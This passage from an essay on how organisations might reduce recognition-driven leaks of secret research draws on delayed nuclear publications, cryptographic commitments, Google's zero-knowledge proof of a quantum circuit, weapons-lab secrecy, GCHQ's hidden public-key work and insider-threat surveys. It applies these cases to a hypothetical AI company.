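A project can also make leaking less rewarding by giving researchers credit for work that stays secret. It can promise to publish their work later, help them prove that they have a result without revealing it, or honour them among colleagues who already know the secret. Delayed publication kept valuable nuclear research from Germany in 1940, though fear of the Nazis probably did more than the promise of credit to keep physicists quiet. Nobody has shown that any of these methods reduces leaks by people seeking recognition.

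### Postponing papers in 1939 and 1940

In early 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that Germany would use this to build a bomb, and wanted laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark to stop publishing on the subject. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes the telegram in which Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf proposed the plan to a French team. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, which would certify who had made each discovery first but delay printing the papers.

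Frédéric Joliot, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, the French team, refused. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, but the three also worried about recognition and funding. They doubted everybody would keep to the pact, and thought anyone who broke it would eclipse them. They expected trouble raising money to develop nuclear power if they weren't the first to publish. An American news release had also wrongly described their latest discovery as a confirmation of somebody else's.

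In April the French team published an estimate of how many neutrons each split nucleus releases, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments. The team's wish for credit and money helped to spread dangerous knowledge, though this was not a leak because they had not promised to keep quiet.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had more success in 1940. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official history of the bomb project, Breit proposed in April that a committee control publication in all American scientific journals. The editors agreed to send the committee their papers on uranium, and the committee let only a limited number of researchers see the sensitive ones. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish these papers eventually, with their original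 dates, and to acknowledge the authors' public spirit.

He was right about the most famous ones. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted two letters on the discovery of plutonium to *Physical Review* in January and March 1941, and the journal printed them in April 1946. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reproduces correspondence from that spring, in which the journal's editor listed 18 withheld papers and reported that their authors favoured publication. Seaborg and Edwin McMillan shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 1951, so the five-year delay doesn't seem to have deprived them of credit.

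Holding results back also seems to have worked. In the spring of 1940, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used to build a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but he agreed when a senior colleague at Columbia University asked. German scientists later got this measurement wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to a rare form of hydrogen and never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

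But Fermi held back his result because a colleague he respected had asked him to, not because anyone had offered him credit. American physicists accepted Breit's plan while the German army was defeating France, and most of them wanted to keep the research from Germany as much as Breit did. The plan also could not stop authors who didn't realise their work was sensitive. That June, McMillan and Philip Abelson published the first step towards making plutonium because they had not seen its connection to fission.

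The physicists also had no rival employer offering them a fortune. Even so, Szilard worried that delays would hurt young scientists who had not yet made their names, and he suggested a fund to supplement their salaries. An AI researcher has much more to gain by talking. In the earlier example of a dinner with a manager from another company, FrontierOrg's engineer expected to gain $10,000 and lose $6,000 by describing the training recipe. A promise of credit next year would keep her quiet if it reduced her gain from talking now by more than 40%. If the better job were worth ten times as much to her, the promise would have to reduce that gain by more than 94%.

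### Proving a date with a cryptographic commitment

An author who didn't trust a journal to keep her paper secret could once have left it with a notary in a sealed, dated envelope. A cryptographic commitment serves the same purpose without a notary. It uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the fingerprint.

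FrontierOrg's engineer could use one in four steps:

1. She writes up the recipe and adds a long random number at the end.
2. She computes the file's fingerprint and posts it publicly, which fixes the date.
3. When the company no longer needs the secret, it releases the file.
4. Anyone can compute the fingerprint again and check that it matches the one she posted.

The random number is essential for a secret this short. Without it, a competitor could compute the fingerprints of a few thousand likely sentences, such as "put the hardest data last", and see whether one matched.

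A commitment proves that the engineer had the text on a certain date, but not that the recipe worked. She could post the fingerprints of 100 guesses and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. FrontierOrg could prevent this by keeping a public register with one entry per project.

An author under Google DeepMind's six-month embargo could use a commitment to prove when she had her result, even if somebody else published first. Commitments could also have settled part of the dispute over the Navier–Stokes method. If Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had posted fingerprints of their drafts over the summer, they could now prove how much they had before September 8, though not whether OpenAI had heard about their work.

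The engineer would still have to wait for her credit, and she would depend on the company to release the file. FrontierOrg could promise a release date. If the rest of the field would catch up with the recipe in about eight months, releasing the file after a year would do the company little harm. But she might want a new job before then, and an interviewer couldn't judge her work from a string of random-looking characters.

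### Google's zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof is stronger than a commitment because it shows that a secret result is correct. Google used one in March 2026 when it announced that a future quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much of the internet's traffic, with fewer resources than previously thought. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated that the attack would take a few minutes on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Earlier estimates of the number of qubits were nearly 20 times higher. The researchers wanted to warn people without giving attackers the circuit, the sequence of operations the computer would carry out.

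Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains zero-knowledge proofs with an example. Somebody runs a public program that adds two secret numbers, and publishes the answer, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

In Google's case, the secret input was the circuit. The public program tested whether the circuit gave the right answers on 9,024 inputs and counted the qubits and operations it used. The program generated these inputs from the circuit itself, so Google could not simply choose ones that a faulty circuit would pass. Google also published the circuit's fingerprint as a commitment. Babbush and colleagues say that the proof revealed only two facts about the method, and that experts would have guessed both.

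A proof of this kind is only as reliable as the program behind it. Trail of Bits, a security company, found mistakes in Google's program and used them to produce a false proof that passed Google's check. The circuit in the false proof contained nearly 6 million Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive operations, but the program counted none. The mistakes did not affect Google's scientific results, and Google fixed them.

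The secret lasted about two months. On June 1, Craig Gidney, one of the Google researchers, announced in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, had matched the hidden circuits. Schrottenloher published his own circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). He had found the key ideas in Google's earlier papers, one of which explained a more compact way to multiply while addressing a different problem. An open competition then improved on Google's circuits. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) reports a circuit with 1,162 qubits and about 1.7 million Toffoli gates, compared with 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million gates for the smaller of Google's two, although the counts follow slightly different rules.

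Gidney had found the improvement about a year before it was rediscovered, so it stayed secret for roughly ten months before the announcement and two months after it. The announcement may not have caused the rediscovery, because Google's revealing paper on multiplication had been out for only about four months when the proof appeared. But Gidney thinks that such proofs attract people to a problem and assure them that it has a solution. He writes that the competition was a direct result of Google's paper. When Google announced the proof, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) urged other teams to follow Google's example. Two months later, Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly."

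The proof worked well as a way to get credit. Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher on being the first to match Google's circuits, and nobody seems to dispute that Google had them first. A company could use such a proof to impress recruits or investors without explaining its method, but it would also reveal to competitors which researchers know the secret. Gidney worries that criminals would force the secret out of them, but a rival AI company could try to get it by offering them jobs.

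Zero-knowledge proofs would also be hard to apply to most AI secrets. Testing a circuit on 9,024 inputs takes fairly little computation, but to prove that a recipe halves the cost of training, FrontierOrg would have to prove every step of at least one large training run. Proving a step takes far more computation than carrying it out. The company could more easily prove that a secret model gets a certain score on a test, but letting people use the model would show that just as well.

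### An audience inside the fence

The American nuclear weapons laboratories let their scientists earn recognition from colleagues without publishing openly. In *Secret Science*, Westwick (2000) describes a "classified community" with its own secret conferences, publications and interlocking committees. He argues that scientists accepted secrecy during the Cold War partly out of patriotism and partly because it was practical.

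This community did little for its members' reputations outside it. *Working with Secrets*, a page compiled by the New Mexico disarmament group LASG, quotes interviews with Los Alamos and Sandia staff that Debra Rosenthal published in 1990. Staff could not list classified projects on a public CV, and some academics refused to send them drafts of papers. One man told her, "The longer you stay in weapons work, the harder it is to leave." A young weapons designer complained that nobody reviewed his group's work, so people could do it very badly without anyone knowing. LASG opposes the laboratories' work, so its extracts may leave out contented scientists.

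The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, whom LASG also quotes, found that secrecy gave the scientists a different kind of reward by making them a privileged but somewhat isolated elite and strengthening their loyalty to the group. An AI company could encourage the same feeling, and a researcher admired by colleagues she respects may care less about impressing a stranger at a conference.

None of this shows that internal recognition reduced leaks. The laboratories also had security clearances, criminal penalties and strict rules about safes and computers, which could explain their staff's silence equally well. The system failed at least once, with Peter Lee of Los Alamos. The laboratories probably also kept some staff because other employers could not see their work. AI companies, however, hire from one small group of people, so a rival can often find out who is good without a CV.

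Internal talks also conflict with compartments. Suppose FrontierOrg lets the 12 people who know the recipe present it to 48 colleagues, so that 60 people know it. At the 1% yearly risk per person assumed earlier, the chance of a leak each year would rise from 11% to 45%. The talks would reduce leaks only if they made each person less than a fifth as likely to leak the recipe. The company could instead give a prize and a promotion for work that it describes only in general terms, though colleagues who don't know what the winner did may not be very impressed.

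### GCHQ's 24-year silence

Staff at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, kept one of the century's most important mathematical ideas secret without public credit. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. James Ellis realised that this might not be necessary. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* explains the idea with padlocks. Bob hands out open padlocks, anybody can use one to lock a box for him, and only he has the key. Ellis could not find the mathematics to make this work, but two younger colleagues, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson, each found a way.

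Researchers outside the agency soon had the same ideas:

| Idea | Secret paper | Public rediscovery |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 |
| The method now called RSA | Cocks, 1973 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 |
| The key exchange now called Diffie–Hellman | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

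*Going to war over prime numbers*, in Times Higher Education, reports that GCHQ did not reveal its work until December 1997, when it released the first of six papers written between 1970 and 1987. Cocks waited 24 years for public credit, but the methods were secret for only two to six years. After that, the agency was mostly protecting the fact that it had found them first.

The inventors lost much of the credit for their methods, which carry other people's names. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, written after the announcement, did not expect that to change. Ellis wrote his own account of the discovery, but it did not appear in his lifetime, according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*. All three received an award from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in 2010 (*So who invented public key encryption?*, 2019). GCHQ also benefited from the credit once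 it could safely claim it. Its director released two of Ellis's papers to accompany a speech at MIT, The Aperiodical reports.

Science lost less than it might have, because outsiders took only a few years to catch up. GCHQ made little use of the idea. Cocks says in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that the agency seriously considered it but decided, correctly at the time, that it was too expensive. Schneier thinks GCHQ never understood what it had, and points out that it missed digital signatures, which let people prove who wrote a message. He also claims GCHQ didn't see the method as a way to manage keys, but according to Chalkdust, Ellis's original aim was to make sharing keys cheaper. Open publication helped most by letting many people find uses that three specialists in military codes had not thought of.

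The case shows that people can keep an important secret for decades without public recognition. It doesn't show how often they do, since it concerns three people and is famous because they were unusual. Their silence also wasn't quite perfect. Diffie had picked up hints about Ellis from an acquaintance at the NSA, and went to see Ellis in 1982. Ellis explained nothing, but he revealed that GCHQ had had the idea when he told Diffie, "you did more with it than we did".

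AI companies could not easily copy this, because GCHQ's staff had a duty to their country and no competitor could legally hire them to use what they knew. A researcher in California can join a rival at any time, and she has a strong reason to leave if somebody else becomes famous for a method she invented but had to keep secret.

### Support at work

Employers can also try to make staff feel appreciated, which might reduce both their resentment and their need for outside praise. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016) examines whether this helps. The Carnegie Mellon University team began with three cases in which disgruntled insiders deliberately harmed their employers. They rated each insider from −2 to +2 on engagement with the job, connection with colleagues and feeling supported by the organisation. Only the rating for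 support was negative in all three cases. Two of the insiders got on fairly well with their colleagues at the time.

The team then surveyed a group of about 90 organisations that share information about insider threats. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat* (2017), 23 gave usable answers. One person at each organisation, usually a specialist in security, personnel or law, estimated how well supported the staff felt and how often they committed theft or sabotage involving computers.

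Organisations with better support reported less misbehaviour. One extra point on the five-point support scale was associated with a misbehaviour score about one point lower (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.7 points). The link with fair treatment was weaker, at about a third of a point.

This is weak evidence that support prevents leaks. Each respondent estimated both numbers, so somebody who liked her employer may have rated it well on both. Misbehaviour could also make managers less supportive. Only 22% of respondents answered every question, and the team estimated the missing answers statistically. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their sample can't represent organisations in general and that they haven't shown cause and effect.

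They also simulated an organisation with about 1,000 staff. It had six incidents in 20 years, or three if employees became dissatisfied half as fast and recovered 50% faster. But the team had assumed that 0.2% of disgruntled employees attack each year, so reducing the number of disgruntled employees was certain to reduce attacks in the simulation.

A later article from the same line of research, *Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence*, recommends fair pay, clear criteria for promotion, and rewards and recognition based on performance. In a follow-up survey it describes, members of the same group worried that too much monitoring and control could damage trust and drive away good staff. Neither survey tested whether changing how an organisation treats its people reduces incidents.

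The results may not apply to recognition leaks, because the 2016 survey mostly measured malicious acts. An engineer who feels well supported has less reason to steal files out of anger, but she may be prouder of her team and more eager to tell people about it. The article's advice to pay staff in line with industry standards is also hard to follow in AI, because when a competitor offers several times as much, a company can match the offer for only a few people.

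A large AI company could run a better test by giving half its teams, chosen at random, fixed release dates, internal prizes and a register of commitments, and leaving the other half as they were. Reviewers who didn't know which teams had the scheme would count the drafts that contained a protected detail. If the scheme cut the share of such drafts from 10% to 5%, the company would need about 430 drafts from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Drafts would not show what people disclose in informal conversation, so the company would also need an anonymous survey of both halves.
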